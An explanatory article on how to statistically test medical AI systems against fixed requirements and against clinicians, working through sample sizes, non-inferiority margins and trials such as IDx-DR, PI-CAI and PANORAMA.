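Suppose that p₀ is 75%, that the test set includes 100 ill people, and that the hospital tolerates a 2.5% risk of a false pass. (Medical trials often use 2.5% for a one-sided test, because the usual 5% in a two-sided test allows 2.5% on each side.) For a system with a true sensitivity of exactly 75%,

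P(X ≥ 84) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(100−k), summed over k = 84 to 100, ≈ 0.021.

The chance of finding at least 83 is about 0.038, which is too high, so the pass mark is 84. To show that it exceeds the requirement, a system has to score at least nine points above it.

| True sensitivity | Chance of finding at least 84 of 100 |
|---|---|
| 75% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 19% |
| 85% | 67% |
| 90% | 98% |

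A system with a true sensitivity of 80% meets the hospital's standard but fails this test four times in five. The hospital can use more cases, or accept that the test will reliably pass only systems that are much better than the minimum.

The confidence bound again leads to the same decision as the test. The exact lower 97.5% bound is 75.3% for a system that finds 84 of the 100 ill people and 74.2% for one that finds 83. Bibiza‐Freiwald, Vach and Zapf (2025), in *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort*, recommend confidence intervals over hypothesis tests alone because they are more informative. For example, a second hospital that requires 70% can use the same interval to decide whether the system meets its requirement.

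The organiser must choose the interval method in advance, because methods can disagree near the pass mark. The simplest textbook method, the Wald interval, subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed share. For 83 of 100 it gives a lower bound of 75.6%, so a system that fails the exact test would pass. Using the Wald interval would make the true risk of a false pass 3.8% rather than 2.5%.

### How many cases a test needs

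Planners usually estimate the number of cases with a formula. They choose p₀, guess the system's true performance p₁, and decide how much power they want. The number of ill patients is then approximately

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where z_α is 1.96 for a 2.5% risk of a false pass, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, 1.04 for 85% or 1.28 for 90%. The two terms in the numerator measure how much luck can move the score of a system at p₀ and of a system at p₁. The denominator is the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases.

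| True sensitivity | Ill patients needed to show that it exceeds 75%, with 80% power |
|---|---|
| 95% | 27 |
| 90% | 54 |
| 85% | 132 |
| 80% | 562 |
| 77% | about 3,600 |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Validation of Deep Learning-Based Grading Model for Diabetic Retinopathy*, used this formula to plan a trial of EyeWisdom V1, a Chinese program that grades photographs of the retina. They set the minimum sensitivity at 85%, which they considered equivalent to that of doctors in lower-level hospitals, and a pilot test led them to expect 89%. Because the gap was only four points, they needed 580 images showing disease.

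These numbers count only ill patients. If 1.1% of women at screening have cancer, an organiser who samples at random needs about 12,000 women to find 132 with cancer, so it is expensive to discover late that a system has little chance of passing. Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues propose an early check to avoid this. The organiser recruits from the target population and, after 10% to 30% of the planned sample, temporarily adds ill patients from other sources until the ill and healthy groups are equal in size. If sensitivity or specificity is then below a floor set somewhat under the requirement, the organiser stops. Otherwise the organiser finishes recruiting, removes the added patients and runs the test as planned.

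An early look that can only fail a system doesn't create extra false passes. It might make the final estimates too high, because only systems that did well early reach the end, but Bibiza‐Freiwald and colleagues simulated 7,776 scenarios and judged this bias negligible. An early look that could also pass a system would need a stricter pass mark, because an unfit system would have two chances to pass by luck.

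### When a system has to make almost no errors

For dangerous errors, such as telling a patient with a heart attack to stay at home, the requirement may be an error rate close to zero. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A system that makes no errors in n cases has an error rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To show that its error rate is below one in 1,000, a system must make no errors in about 3,000 cases. If the accepted risk of a false pass is 2.5% instead of 5%, the 3 becomes 3.7.

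A test that allows no errors also has little power. A system with an error rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, would get through 3,000 cases without an error only 22% of the time. With about 4,700 cases and one error allowed, its chance of passing rises to about 32%. The organiser has to choose the number of cases and allowed errors beforehand, because adding cases after the first error would be a second attempt at the same test.

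### Requiring both sensitivity and specificity

If a requirement sets both a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity, the system has to pass both tests. Researchers therefore don't have to make each test stricter, as they do when they compare many pairs of systems on a leaderboard.

If a system has perfect specificity but a true sensitivity of exactly 75%, the highest value that still counts as unfit, it will always pass the specificity test but will pass the sensitivity test at most 2.5% of the time. Its chance of a false pass is therefore at most 2.5%. If its specificity is also at the limit, it must pass both tests by chance, and the probability falls to about 0.06%. No unfit system can have more than a 2.5% chance of passing. Statisticians call this procedure, in which a system must pass both tests, an *intersection–union test*.

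Requiring a system to pass both tests makes a good enough system more likely to fail. The ill and healthy patients are different people, so the overall power is the product of the two tests' powers, as *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* explains. A system with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 64% chance of passing both. Raising the chance on each test to 90% gives an 81% chance overall, but it increases the number of ill patients needed in the example from 132 to about 171.

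The result also depends on how the organiser defines the disease. Zhang and colleagues required 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and their program performed very differently at three levels of severity.

| What counts as disease | Sensitivity | Specificity | Verdict against 85% and 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diabetic eye disease | 98.2% | 74.5% | specificity too low |
| Moderate or worse | 93.0% | 93.3% | passes both |
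| Severe or worse | 80.5% | 98.0% | sensitivity too low |

The program, the images and the readers were the same each time. If organisers don't name one definition before the test, they can pick the row that passes.

### The trial of IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the retina, and people often notice nothing until they start to lose their sight. In the US, fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a specialist checking its answer. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised in any field of medicine.

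Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known eye disease. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training, because this was how clinics would use the product. IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial. An outside contractor locked the software before the trial began, handled maintenance, and kept the company from accessing the images and results. The researchers did not analyse any results until the trial ended.

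After photographs were taken for the software, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional pictures of each patient's eyes, and also took a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs, and the majority grade was the reference standard. The photographers, the readers, the clinic staff and the statisticians never saw the software's results. Each patient counted once, according to the worse eye.

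The null hypotheses were that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%. The researchers tested each at a one-sided 2.5% significance level and required the system to pass both tests. Assuming a true sensitivity of 85% and a true specificity of 82.5%, they calculated that they needed 149 patients with disease and 682 without.

Too few of the early participants had the disease. Without seeing any results, the statistician switched recruitment towards people with high blood sugar, as the protocol specified. Even those with healthy eyes might differ from the usual patients, so the researchers also planned in advance to correct the specificity for the change in recruitment.

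In the study, 819 patients could be analysed. The software detected disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it, a sensitivity of 87.4% with a lower bound of 81.1%. It correctly cleared 556 of the 621 patients without disease, a specificity of 89.5% with a lower bound of 86.5%. The planned statistical model estimated sensitivity at 87.2% and specificity at 90.7%. Both lower bounds were well above the null values, so the system passed.

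Leaving out patients with no usable result could have made the software look more accurate than it was. The readers couldn't complete a grading for 40 patients, so the researchers assumed the software was wrong about all of them. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, still above 75%. The software rejected the photographs of another 33 patients as too poor. The product's instructions tell doctors to retest or refer such patients, so they wouldn't leave with a false all-clear.

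An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a lower figure in the clinics because the wider photographs showed disease outside the software's field of view, novices took the software's pictures, and the patients were an ordinary mix rather than a selected group. A requirement of 90% would have looked easy to meet after the laboratory study, but the software would not have met it in the trial.

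### Did the trial test 75% or 85%?

Many accounts of the trial state that it required a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The confusion begins in the trial paper. Its abstract lists these values as "superiority endpoints" that the software exceeded, but the methods section gives them as the alternative values, meaning the performance the planners assumed. The null values there are 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a web page that reproduces the FDA's decision summary, lists 85% and 82.5% as the "performance thresholds".

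The paper's sample sizes show which values the test used. With a null value of 75%, an assumed sensitivity of 85% and 85% power, the sample size formula gives 149 patients with disease, matching the paper. For specificity, a null value of 77.5%, an assumed value of 82.5% and 90% power give 682 patients without disease, which also matches. (The chance of passing both tests under these assumptions was therefore about 77%.) The worst-case analysis also supports these values, since Abràmoff and colleagues report that a sensitivity of 80.7% would still have ruled out the hypothesis they were testing.

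Six years later, in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, a paper on the software's successor, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) explained where the null values come from. Clinical experts in a process led by the FDA had settled on thresholds of 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers then allowed a margin of 5 points for sensitivity and 2.5 points for specificity.

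| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Null value, which the data had to refute | 75% | 77.5% |
| Experts' threshold, before the margin | 80% | 80% |
| Performance assumed in planning | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result in the 2018 trial | 87.2% | 90.7% |

The difference matters because the trial did not show that the software's sensitivity exceeds 85%. With 198 ill patients, the software had to find at least 161 to pass an exact test against a requirement of 75%, and at least 179 against a requirement of 85%. It found 173. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would find at least 173 in about one in five such trials. The specificity result is stronger, since its lower bound exceeds 82.5% as well.

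The 2018 paper also connects the 85% and 82.5% to "pre-specified regulatory requirements", so the FDA may have wanted the observed results to exceed those values in addition to the hypothesis test. That would be a much weaker condition, because a system with a true sensitivity of 85% scores above 85% about half the time.

Copying the wrong number as the null value could leave a trial with little chance of success. Suppose a company develops a system as good as IDx-DR, with a true sensitivity of 87.2%, and tests it on 149 patients with the disease against a null value of 85%. The system would have to detect at least 136 cases to pass, which it would do only about 8% of the time. An 85% chance of passing would take about 2,300 patients with the disease.

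### Two eyes from one patient

The calculations so far assume that the cases are independent. Photographs of a person's two eyes usually aren't, because diabetes tends to affect both eyes and because cataracts or a restless patient can spoil both photographs. The FDA's rules for this type of device, which Innolitics also reproduces, forbid developers to treat several samples from one patient as independent without justification.

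Suppose a test set has 100 patients with disease in both eyes, and the organiser treats the 200 eyes as independent. To meet a requirement of 75% sensitivity, a system must find the disease in at least 163 eyes. If the system always finds the disease in both of a patient's eyes or in neither, it must find it in at least 82 of the 100 patients. A system with a true sensitivity of 75% would do this 6.3% of the time, which is two and a half times the 2.5% risk of a false pass that the organiser intended.

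Real eyes fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between the results for a patient's two eyes, n patients with two diseased eyes each provide as much information as 2n/(1 + ρ) independent eyes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 200 eyes provide as much information as about 133 independent eyes. The 2018 trial avoided the problem by giving each patient one result.

The successor's software, LumineticsGo, uses a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and shows a smaller part of the retina. Its trial enrolled 626 people at eight primary care practices between March and November 2023 and counted each eye separately. The researchers kept the null values of 75% and 77.5% and calculated the confidence bounds with a *clustered bootstrap*. This method repeatedly draws patients at random from the trial, keeping each patient's two eyes together, and recalculates the sensitivity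 each time. The spread of the results then reflects the number of patients and not just the number of eyes.

The system narrowly passed. Its sensitivity was 79.6% (lower bound 75.1%) and its specificity was 88.4% (lower bound 86.1%). When the researchers counted patients instead of eyes, as in 2018, sensitivity was 81.5% (lower bound 76.9%).

Some details make the pass look even narrower. The planned analysis raised the share of severe cases to match the target population. In the paper's worst-case analysis, which counts every diseased eye with a poor photograph as missed, the software found 220 of 341 diseased eyes, or 64.5%. Leaving out the 30 or so eyes with poor photographs gives 220 of 311, or 71%, which is hard to reconcile with the main result of 79.6%. The severity adjustment may explain part of the gap. The worst case is harsher than real use, though, because the software refers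 patients whose photographs it can't read.

The reference standard mattered more than any of this. When experts graded the same handheld photographs that the software analyzed, its sensitivity against their grades was 97.3%. Disease outside the frame didn't count as missed, because the experts couldn't see it either.

Abràmoff and colleagues accept that the new system finds a smaller share of the ill people it examines, but argue that it can still find more ill people overall because more clinics can afford it. The share of all ill people found is roughly the sensitivity times the share of patients with usable photographs times the share of the population with access. The old system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and usable results for 96.1% of patients, compared with 81.5% and 95.8% for the new one, so the new system finds more ill people if it reaches at least about 7% more people. This is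 a reasonable argument for a lower requirement where patients would otherwise go unexamined, but the trial did not measure how many people the new system reaches.

### Requirements for each group of patients

A system can meet a requirement on average but fail it for one group, so the 2024 trial tested whether sensitivity and specificity differed by sex, race or ethnicity. It found no significant differences, and the paper concludes that the system showed no bias of these kinds.

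That conclusion is too strong. The null hypothesis in these tests is that the groups are equal, so a system can easily "pass" when the sample is small. Two of the six p-values were below 0.07, which doesn't prove a difference but isn't reassuring. A hospital that cares about a group should test whether sensitivity within that group exceeds p₀, which puts the burden of proof on the system, as in the test on all patients.

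Testing the requirement separately in each group takes many more patients. The analysis included 98 Black participants, of whom about 38 were ill if the disease was as common among them as in the whole trial (39%). To pass a test of the 75% sensitivity requirement, a system would have to detect at least 34 of those 38, and one with a true sensitivity of 85% would do so only about 31% of the time. To give such a system an 80% chance of passing, the trial would need about 132 ill patients in each group.

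If the system has to pass in every group, the organiser doesn't need a stricter pass mark, for the same reason as with sensitivity and specificity. But the powers multiply again, so with four groups and 80% power in each, a fit system passes all four only 41% of the time. If the organiser would instead approve the system for whichever groups it passes in, each group adds a chance of a false pass, so the tolerated risk has to be divided among the groups. A practical compromise is to require the full standard overall and a somewhat lower minimum in each group, and to state both in advance.

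### Borrowing the requirement for another disease

Font, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening*, took the correct null values from the IDx-DR trial, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, but applied them to a different task. Their system combines five neural networks to detect several diseases of the central retina, including macular degeneration and diabetic disease, as well as signs of glaucoma. They tested it on photographs of 2,839 people who had workplace health checks in Spain. Its sensitivity was 92.9% and its specificity 86.8%, so it easily passed both tests.

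The overall sensitivity depends heavily on which abnormal images are in the test set. The health checks produced 321 abnormal images, none with diabetic disease and only 14 with macular degeneration, so the researchers added 534 images of those two diseases from other collections to match the general population. The system did best on these two diseases, flagging 99% of the images with macular degeneration and all of those with diabetic disease. It flagged only 71% of images with signs of glaucoma, and the network specialising in glaucoma had a sensitivity of 53.6%.

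The published counts for each disease imply that the system found at most 253 (79%) of the 321 abnormal images that actually came from the health checks. It would have needed to find 257 to pass an exact test against 75%. So the system passes for a population with a lot of macular degeneration, but probably wouldn't have passed for the employees in the study. Font and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't reliable for glaucoma. Their binomial test doesn't adjust for people who contributed both eyes.

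They describe their results as higher than the FDA requires for approval. But the FDA has no single standard, even for diabetic eye disease. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* reports that the acceptance criteria for a similar product, which the FDA cleared in 2022, were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%. The 75% threshold in the IDx-DR trial was a judgement about people with diabetes, who should be examined every year and so get another chance if the software misses something. There is no particular reason to apply it to office workers with a median age of 43 who may not have another eye check for years.

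### Language models and messages from Medicaid patients

In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) modeled a test of language models on the IDx-DR trial. Patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, often text their care teams, and a few of these messages describe emergencies. The researchers tested whether AI could identify them. Three doctors independently judged each of 2,000 real messages from three states, without seeing any AI output, and found a hazard in 165.

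The researchers set performance targets in advance. AI working without a doctor had to reach at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. They justified this threshold by citing the IDx-DR trial, whose endpoints they give as 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. For AI whose alarms a clinician would review, they set only a minimum sensitivity, at four levels from 80% to 95%.

No system came near the first target. The study tested 13 configurations, from simple keyword rules to three language models, and hundreds of combinations of them.

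| System | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.8% | 99.5% |
| Best balanced single tool | 59.4% | 59.2% |

The sample was large enough to make this strong evidence that the systems are unfit. The upper confidence bounds for sensitivity are 39.6% for GPT-5.5 and 66.6% for the best balanced tool, so chance can't explain the shortfall from 80%. The result applies to these versions, which their makers have since replaced, working from a single message and unable to ask the patient anything.

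Basu and colleagues report that two arrangements met the second target. One, a simple statistical classifier, found 141 of the 165 hazards (85.5%). They judged it by that observed score, but its lower confidence bound is 79.3%. A system would have to find 143 hazards to show a sensitivity above 80% with a 2.5% risk of a false pass. The researchers also chose the classifier's cut-off by trying many on the test messages themselves, which tends to inflate the score. The other arrangement sends a message to a clinician if at least two of the 13 configurations flag it. It found 155 hazards (93.9%), and its lower bound of 89.2% is above 80%.

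But this second arrangement flags 87.8% of all messages, and a rule that flagged that share at random would find 87.8% of the hazards on average. Clinicians would be spared about one message in eight, and ten of those 244 unseen messages would describe a hazard. The arrangement is barely better than chance, yet it passed because the requirement set a minimum for sensitivity but none for specificity.

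The study also included 41 scenarios that doctors had written to resemble patients' messages, 27 of which contained a hazard. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could consult similar messages that doctors had already labelled, each found all 27 hazards. The lower confidence bound for 27 out of 27 is 87%, so both models would have passed a test of whether their sensitivity exceeds 80%. With the same help on the real messages, Claude Opus 4.7 found 22% of the hazards and GPT-5.5 found 26%.

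## Testing a system against clinicians

Sometimes nobody can say what fixed score a system should have to reach. A hospital may not know how many prostate cancers its radiologists miss on MRI scans, or how many misses would be too many. It can still require that software do no worse than the radiologists who read the scans now. The test then has to measure the clinicians as well as the software. Its result depends on which clinicians take part, what information they have, and how large a shortfall the organiser will accept.

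### Non-inferiority and superiority

No study can show that software is exactly as good as clinicians, because every measurement has some error. The organiser therefore sets a non-inferiority margin, d, the largest acceptable shortfall. If P_AI and P_clin are the true performances of the software and the clinicians, the null hypothesis is that the software falls short by at least the margin:

P_AI − P_clin ≤ −d.

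The software passes if the lower confidence bound of the difference between its score and the clinicians' score (software minus clinicians) is above −d. If d is 5 percentage points, software that scores 1 point below the clinicians passes when the lower bound is −4, while software that scores 1 point above them fails when the lower bound is −6, because the study was too small to rule out a serious shortfall.

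Software that passes the non-inferiority test also shows *superiority*, meaning it is better than the clinicians, if the same lower bound is above 0. The organiser can test both claims without a stricter standard. If the software is worse than the clinicians by more than the margin, any false claim requires it to pass the non-inferiority test by luck, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. If it is within the margin but no better than the clinicians, the claim of non-inferiority is true, and a false claim of superiority happens at most 2.5% of the time. The organiser has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who sees a lower bound of −7 could then decide that 8 points was acceptable.

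Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that the software matches the doctors, so the study still needs a margin. Suppose radiologists find 44 of 50 cancers and the software finds 40. The radiologists find seven that the software misses, and the software finds three that the radiologists miss. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 34% of the time, so the difference isn't significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points worse to 4 points better, so the software could still be missing about 20 more cancers in every 100 than the radiologists. A smaller study would have been even less likely to find a significant difference.

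A non-inferiority test reverses the incentive, since a small study usually fails. If ψ is the share of ill patients on whom the software and the clinicians disagree, and the two are truly equal, the number of ill patients needed is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × ψ / d².

If the system and the clinicians disagree on 20% of ill patients, a test with a 2.5% risk of a false pass and 80% power needs about 630 ill patients for a margin of 5 points. A margin of 10 points needs only about 160, so organisers with a small budget have a reason to choose a wider margin. Better software also needs fewer patients, about 320 for the 5-point margin if it is truly 2 points better than the clinicians.

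Careless labelling can help software pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that it is not worse than clinicians by more than a set margin. Suppose radiologists find 90% of cancers, the software finds 84%, and both wrongly flag 10% of healthy people. The software falls short by 6 points, so it should fail if the margin is 5 points. But if a fifth of the cases labelled as cancer are actually healthy, the measured detection rates drop to 74% and 69.2%, and the shortfall shrinks to 4.8 points. With enough cases, the software would then pass. The same errors would make a superiority test harder to pass.

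### Uncertainty from readers and from cases

If one radiologist reads all the test scans, the study shows only how the software compares with that radiologist. To learn how it compares with radiologists in general, researchers run a *multi-reader multi-case* study, in which many radiologists read the same scans. The researchers treat both the radiologists and the patients as samples, because a different group of either could have given a different result.

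Leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of the readers' average score is

σ_R²/R + σ_C²/N,

where R is the number of readers, N is the number of cases, and σ_R and σ_C measure how much scores vary from reader to reader and from case to case. Suppose the AUROCs of individual radiologists have a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the luck of which 400 patients are in the test adds a standard error of 0.015. With four readers, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.057. With 62 readers it is ±0.032, and with 1,000 readers it is still ±0.030, because they would all be reading the same 400 scans. Comparing the software with the readers on the same scans removes some of this uncertainty, since an easy set of scans raises both scores.

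Reading hundreds of scans takes a long time, so researchers often give each radiologist only some of them. *Evaluating Biparametric Versus Multiparametric Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes the reader study of PI-CAI, a prostate MRI competition, in which the organisers divided 62 radiologists and 400 examinations into four blocks. They balanced the blocks by hospital, share of cancers and readers' experience. Each radiologist read about 100 examinations, for a total of about 6,200 readings instead of 24,800.

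Training also involves luck, because a neural network trained twice on the same data gives two slightly different programs. The 2022 plan for the competition, *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists at Prostate Cancer Detection in MRI* (Saha, Twilt and colleagues), called for training each finalist five to ten times and including the variation in the tests. This helps researchers judge a method, but a hospital installs one trained program and needs a test of that version.

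### What a margin of 0.05 permits

PI-CAI and a later competition on pancreatic cancer, PANORAMA, both set the margin at 0.05 in AUROC. In 100 random pairs of one ill and one healthy person, the software may therefore put up to five more pairs in the wrong order than the radiologists do. We can estimate what this means for patients by assuming that the scores of ill and healthy people follow two bell curves of equal width, with the cut-off set so that 10% of healthy people get a false alarm.

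| Clinicians' AUROC | AUROC at the margin | Cancers clinicians find, per 100 | Cancers found at the margin, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.81 | 60 | 48 |
| 0.88 | 0.83 | 65 | 53 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 85 | 70 |

A margin of 0.05 therefore allows software to miss 11 to 15 more cancers per 100 than clinicians do at this cut-off. The difference is largest when clinicians perform best. At an AUROC of 0.95, clinicians miss 15 cancers in 100, while software with an AUROC of 0.90 misses 30.

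Comparing the PI-CAI readers with each other is another way to judge the margin. Experts, who had read more than 1,000 prostate scans and read over 200 a year, had an AUROC of 0.869 with the full set of images, and the other radiologists had 0.833. The gap of 0.036 is smaller than the margin, so in a large enough study the non-experts would count as non-inferior to the experts, even though a patient who could choose would probably still prefer an expert.

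The margin also doesn't limit how the shortfall is spread across patients. The AUROC is an average over all ill patients, so software can be as good as the radiologists on most tumours and far worse on a few. Suppose 15% of the cancers are small, and radiologists have an AUROC of 0.75 on those. Software that matches the radiologists on the rest but only guesses on the small ones, with an AUROC of 0.5, has an overall AUROC that is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 lower. It would pass a large enough test, although it is useless for the patients who might gain most from an early diagnosis.

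Some studies allow even wider margins. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* tested a program called Pi with a margin of 10 points and found it non-inferior, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.95 for radiologists. At the cut-off chosen beforehand, its sensitivity was 95% and its specificity 67%, against 99% and 73% for the radiologists. Among 1,000 men like those in the study, 310 of whom have significant cancer, the program would miss about 16 cancers and the radiologists about three. The program would also raise about 40 more false alarms. Few patients would call these results equally good, even though the radiologists' 99% is probably too high because the study counted men with a clear scan and no biopsy as healthy.

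Performance can fall with each non-inferiority test if every new system is compared only with the one it replaces. With a margin of 0.05, software scoring 0.81 could replace radiologists scoring 0.86, and its successor could then score as low as 0.76. An organiser can prevent this by always comparing with the original standard or by setting a fixed minimum score.

Doctors can judge a margin on sensitivity and specificity, at the cut-off the hospital will use, more easily than a margin on the AUROC. They can say whether missing two more of every 100 cancers is acceptable, and they may want a much smaller margin for missed cancers than for false alarms. They may also want a separate margin for small tumours, and testing that would require many more patients.

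### PI-CAI: two groups of radiologists, two verdicts

*Artificial intelligence and radiologists in prostate cancer detection on MRI (PI-CAI)* (Saha, Bjartell and Huisman, 2024) compares the AI with two groups of radiologists. The first was 62 readers, from 45 centres in 20 countries, who read 400 of the 1,000 hidden examinations. The second was the radiologists who had originally read all 1,000 scans in routine practice, with the patients' histories and advice from colleagues. The reference standard was laboratory examination of tissue and at least three years of follow-up.

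The AI outperformed the pool of readers, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.86. The ASCO Post's *Prostate Cancer Detection With AI vs Radiologist Readings of MRI* gives the results at the cut-off radiologists normally use. At the radiologists' specificity of 57.7%, the AI found 6.8% more significant cancers. At their sensitivity of 89.4%, it raised 50.4% fewer false alarms, or about 56 instead of 113 among the 267 men without significant cancer. The AI did not have the contrast-enhanced images that the radiologists could use.

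At the same sensitivity of 96.1%, the AI's specificity was 68.9%, compared with 69.0% for radiologists in routine practice. Saha and colleagues report that non-inferiority was "not confirmed", and many summaries repeat this. But their paper also reports that the lower confidence bound of the difference was −4 points, which is within the 5-point margin, so the AI met the usual criterion for non-inferiority.

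The explanation is probably an unusual condition in the 2022 plan. For the comparison with the reader pool, the plan required the lower bound to be inside the margin and the AI's observed score to be higher than the radiologists'. If the organisers applied the same condition to routine practice, the AI failed because it scored 0.1 points lower. Software exactly as good as the radiologists would fail such a test about half the time, however many patients it included, which defeats the purpose of a margin. In *PI-CAI Challenge*, a journal club review for urologists, Sayyid and Klaassen interpreted the same result as non-inferior. The evidence supports their interpretation for specificity at this one cut-off, with the 5-point margin.

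The radiologists in routine practice did much better than the reader pool, which had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 57.7%. Some of the gap may come from the cases, since the pool read only 400 of them. Patient history and advice from colleagues probably helped the radiologists in routine practice too. Readers in a study also know their decisions won't affect a patient.

Verification bias may also favour the original radiologists, because their readings helped decide who had a biopsy. The organisers reduced this bias by following the men for years. They also took up to 40% of the hidden cases from an earlier study in which men with clear scans had biopsies too, according to the PI-CAI data page.

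Routine practice is the right comparison for a hospital whose specialists discuss difficult scans, and against it the AI offers no visible gain in accuracy. A clinic where one radiologist reads prostate scans alone may be more like the reader pool. Both would also have to choose a cut-off for the AI. The organisers set the cut-off to match the radiologists' results on the test cases, which is fair for a comparison, but a hospital can't do this for future patients whose diagnoses it doesn't know.

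### PANORAMA

PANORAMA applied nearly the same design to CT scans of the pancreas. Pancreatic cancer is usually fatal because doctors find it late, and early tumours are easy to overlook. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection using standard of care CT scans* (Alves, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the final system on sequestered scans from 1,130 patients in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway, 406 of whom had the cancer. Sixty-eight radiologists from 12 countries, with a median of nine years of experience, read the scans of 391 of these patients, 144 of whom had the cancer.

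In the PANORAMA study, the AI had an AUROC of 0.92 and the radiologists 0.88. The AI passed the non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05, then the superiority test (p = 0.001). OncoDaily's *Findings from the PANORAMA study* gives the errors at three settings, in each of which the AI matches the radiologists on one measure.

| Setting | Error compared | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a specificity of 73.8% | Missed cancers, of 144 | 21 | 13 |
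| Both have a sensitivity of 85.6% | False alarms, of 247 | 65 | 48 |
| Both have a sensitivity of 96.1% | False alarms, of 247 | 138 | 85 |

The gains are large enough to matter, but the radiologists worked without the clinical history and earlier scans they would usually have. A radiologist who knows that a patient has lost weight, or can see that the pancreas has changed since last year, may do better. In PI-CAI, the AI lost its lead when it was compared with doctors who had this sort of information, and the same could happen here.

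Cancer was also far more common in the test than in ordinary practice. At the cut-off used, the AI had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 83.5% on all 1,130 patients. If one in 100 patients having an abdominal scan had pancreatic cancer, this cut-off would produce about 19 false alarms for every cancer found. Radiologists would have the same problem at a similar cut-off, but a hospital that ran the software on every abdominal scan would need a much higher one, and the AI might compare differently with radiologists there.

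### How the hidden cases helped choose the finalists

Both competitions hid their test cases from the entrants but used them twice, first to choose the best programs and then to compare those programs with the radiologists.

In PI-CAI, teams could submit a program every week and see its score on a separate set of 100 hidden cases. Each team then submitted one program for the 1,000 test cases, and the organisers picked the five that scored highest. They retrained these five on thousands of private scans. The final system averaged the five with equal weight and was tested on the same 1,000 cases. *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics* reports that it had an AUROC of 0.93 on all 1,000.

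PANORAMA worked similarly. Its *Data Splits* states that the hidden cohort was used to pick the top five algorithms and later to test all the hypotheses. According to OncoDaily, the final system combined the three best algorithms, from Siemens Healthineers, Cedars-Sinai and Guerbet Research.

Programs that rank first on a set of cases are usually a little lucky on those cases, and some of that luck remains when the organisers test them on the same cases again. As a rough example, suppose 20 equally good teams entered PANORAMA and the organisers ranked their programs on 400 scans. Judging by the published confidence interval, an AUROC measured on that many scans has a standard error of about 0.013. If half of the variance is common to all the programs because they read the same scans, the top three would on average score about 0.013 above their true level.

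That is about a third of the AI's lead over the radiologists. The non-inferiority result would still hold easily, but the evidence for superiority would be weaker than the p-value suggests. The real effect of luck is probably smaller, since some teams were truly better than others and a larger hidden set reduces chance differences. In PI-CAI, the retraining would also have removed some of the luck.

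The PI-CAI radiologists read only 400 of the hidden examinations, so the organisers could easily have avoided the problem by choosing the finalists on the other 600. PANORAMA's organisers could have done the same with the 739 hidden patients outside its reader study. Organisers who also want to compare the AI with routine practice on every case would need a few hundred more cases.

### Interchangeability when biopsies are missing

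The PI-CAI system took about 30 minutes per scan on ordinary cloud computers. Its successor, PI-CAI-2B, is based on one of its five programs and takes four to seven minutes. Because the faster program is trained on different data, it needs its own test. Saha, Bosma and colleagues (2025) set out the protocol in *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening*. They planned to train the program on 18,371 examinations and test it on 2,010 men from three earlier trials, in 20 cities that contributed no training data.

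Many of these men never had a biopsy, because doctors rarely offer one after a clear scan. If a radiologist cleared a man without a biopsy and the program flags him, nobody can say which is right. Excluding the men without biopsies would remove most of the healthy ones, and counting them as healthy would introduce verification bias. Saha and colleagues therefore chose to test *interchangeability* rather than accuracy, meaning whether replacing a radiologist with the program would change the diagnoses any more than replacing that radiologist with another one.

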